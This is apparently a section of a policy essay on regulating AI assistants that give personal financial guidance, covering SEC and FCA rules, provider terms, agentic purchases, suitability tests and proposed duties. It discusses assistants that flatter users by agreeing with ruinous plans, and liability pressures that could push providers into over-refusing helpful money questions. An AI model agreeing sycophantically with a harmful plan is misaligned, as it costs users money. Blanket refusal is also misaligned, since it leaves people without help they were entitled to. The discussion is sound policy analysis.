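In the United States, SEC guidance for robo-advisers, which are regulated, covers something close to a user's leaning toward one option, though only at the staff level. In 2017, staff suggested that when clients choose a portfolio other than the recommended one, the service explain why another might fit better, perhaps with a pop-up that alerts clients when their choice conflicts with their stated aims.

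Regulated firms may respond to these duties by saying less. A bank's assistant can give facts without making a recommendation, though the Consumer Duty still applies. Mills reports that firms complain they can't offer the personal support that unregulated assistants give. A customer who doesn't get a recommendation from the bank can ask ChatGPT instead, but loses the regulatory protection by doing so.

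### What providers forbid and what their products do

The main providers tell users not to treat their assistants as financial advisers. Google's terms warn users against relying on its AI services for financial advice. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms barred people from relying on Claude to buy or sell securities or to get advice about financial products, on the grounds that Anthropic isn't a registered adviser. OpenAI's 2025 usage policy prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

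These terms don't match how people use the products, since Anthropic's own study found people asking Claude for guidance about money. Calling an answer "not advice" doesn't settle whether it is advice. But a disclaimer may help a provider argue that users had no reason to rely on the answer, and it could also be evidence against the mutual understanding that the American pension test requires.

AI assistants are also moving closer to the point where users buy financial products. In November 2025, OpenAI and the software company Intuit announced a deal to bring services such as TurboTax and Credit Karma into ChatGPT. With permission, these services could use the user's financial data to suggest credit cards, loans or mortgages. A user who asks for good rates on a $50,000 loan could then get actual offers instead of general tips about comparing lenders.

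Some assistants can also make purchases through accounts the user has connected. When OpenAI released an agent for ChatGPT in 2025, it trained the agent to ask permission before buying anything and to refuse bank transfers. Asking permission protects users from purchases they didn't want, but it does little about validation bias, because a borrower who is set on buying bitcoin will approve the purchase.

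Mills describes five stages of growing autonomy, from AI as a tool to AI that acts within agreed limits while a person watches. In the fourth stage, AI prepares an action and a person approves it. Filling in a loan application by hand takes time, during which the applicant may have second thoughts. If an agreeable assistant completes the form, the only remaining check may be the approval of a user who is already enthusiastic about the loan.

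Responsibility also becomes harder to trace when an assistant, a lender and a payment company each handle part of a transaction. Mills points out that existing payment rules assume a human approves each payment. The FCA will consider whether those rules need to change for AI agents, according to Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026). In the United States, an AI company that took a fee for each securities trade it arranged would look more like a broker, and could face rules that wouldn't apply if it charged a monthly subscription.

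### Would a suitability rule catch mere agreement?

Even if suitability rules covered every assistant, they would miss much of the problem, because they generally apply only to recommendations. Suppose the 58-year-old tells an assistant that they have decided to put their whole pension into one technology fund. These four replies all help the plan along:

| Reply | Would it count as a recommendation? |
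|---|---|
| "You have seven years until 65, so this fund suits you." | Almost certainly |
| "You're right, I was too cautious. Go ahead." | Probably |
| "That's a well-considered plan. Here's how to open an account." | Unclear |
| "These three platforms charge the least for that fund." | Probably not |

The last reply would pass even though it could do as much damage as the first. Providers might also respond to the rule by training their assistants to avoid phrases like "suits you" while still helping with whatever the user proposed.

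The Consumer Duty comes closer to covering a chatbot, because it can apply without a recommendation. But a user who asks only about dealing charges has said nothing about their savings, so a rule would cover that case only if it required the assistant to ask about them.

### Proposals for new duties

Lawmakers could require an assistant to ask a few questions before it helps with a large or irreversible decision. For the cryptocurrency loan, it might have to ask what savings the borrower has and whether their salary would cover the payments. A clarifying question changed the models' advice in Bakshi and colleagues' test. But users would have to share more financial data, which the provider might use for other purposes.

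A broader proposal is to give AI providers fiduciary duties. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued since the 2010s that companies holding people's personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care and loyalty to their users. A duty of loyalty could cover how providers train their assistants. If a provider knew that an assistant's excessive agreement kept users subscribed but lost them money, it would have to train the assistant to agree less, even if subscribers left. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors can't easily be loyal to users while also owing loyalty to shareholders who profit from those users.

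Regulators could instead require tests before release. A tester would give the model sound and unsound plans from both keen and doubtful users, including some who ask only a practical question. The model would fail if its warnings depended on how keen the user was, or if it objected to sensible plans as often as to ruinous ones. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so even a basic requirement would have added a missing check. Mills recommends that the FCA build its own ability to assess models, but doesn't want it to certify them.

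Under the Designated Activities Regime, the British Treasury can also regulate a specific activity without requiring every company that carries it out to become an authorised firm. Mills suggests using such tools in stages as evidence of harm appears. The regime seems better suited to assistants than the full adviser rules, because the Treasury could impose a duty to ask or to warn without requiring a suitability report for every question about a savings account.

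### The risk of losing the help

The main objection to all these duties is that providers might stop their assistants from answering personal financial questions. Most people have no professional adviser, and for many of them an assistant may be the only source of advice that covers their whole situation.

Suppose an assistant's answers about money leave 950 out of 1,000 users $200 better off and the other 50 users $2,000 worse off. The gains total $190,000 and the losses $100,000, so the answers do more good than harm. But if the provider must compensate users who lose money and can't charge those who gain, it could owe up to $100,000. It would probably have the assistant refuse such questions, including those where its answers would have helped.

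These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real balance. The objection has some weight because British firms were reluctant to give warnings before targeted support. That reluctance also suggests a compromise, in which a provider could be protected from liability for a plan that went wrong if it had asked the required questions, passed the release tests and warned about the main risk.

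Mills also recommends a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability. It could help people without an adviser even if commercial assistants withdrew. It would need the same tests, though, because its assistant could come to agree too readily if it were trained on users' ratings.
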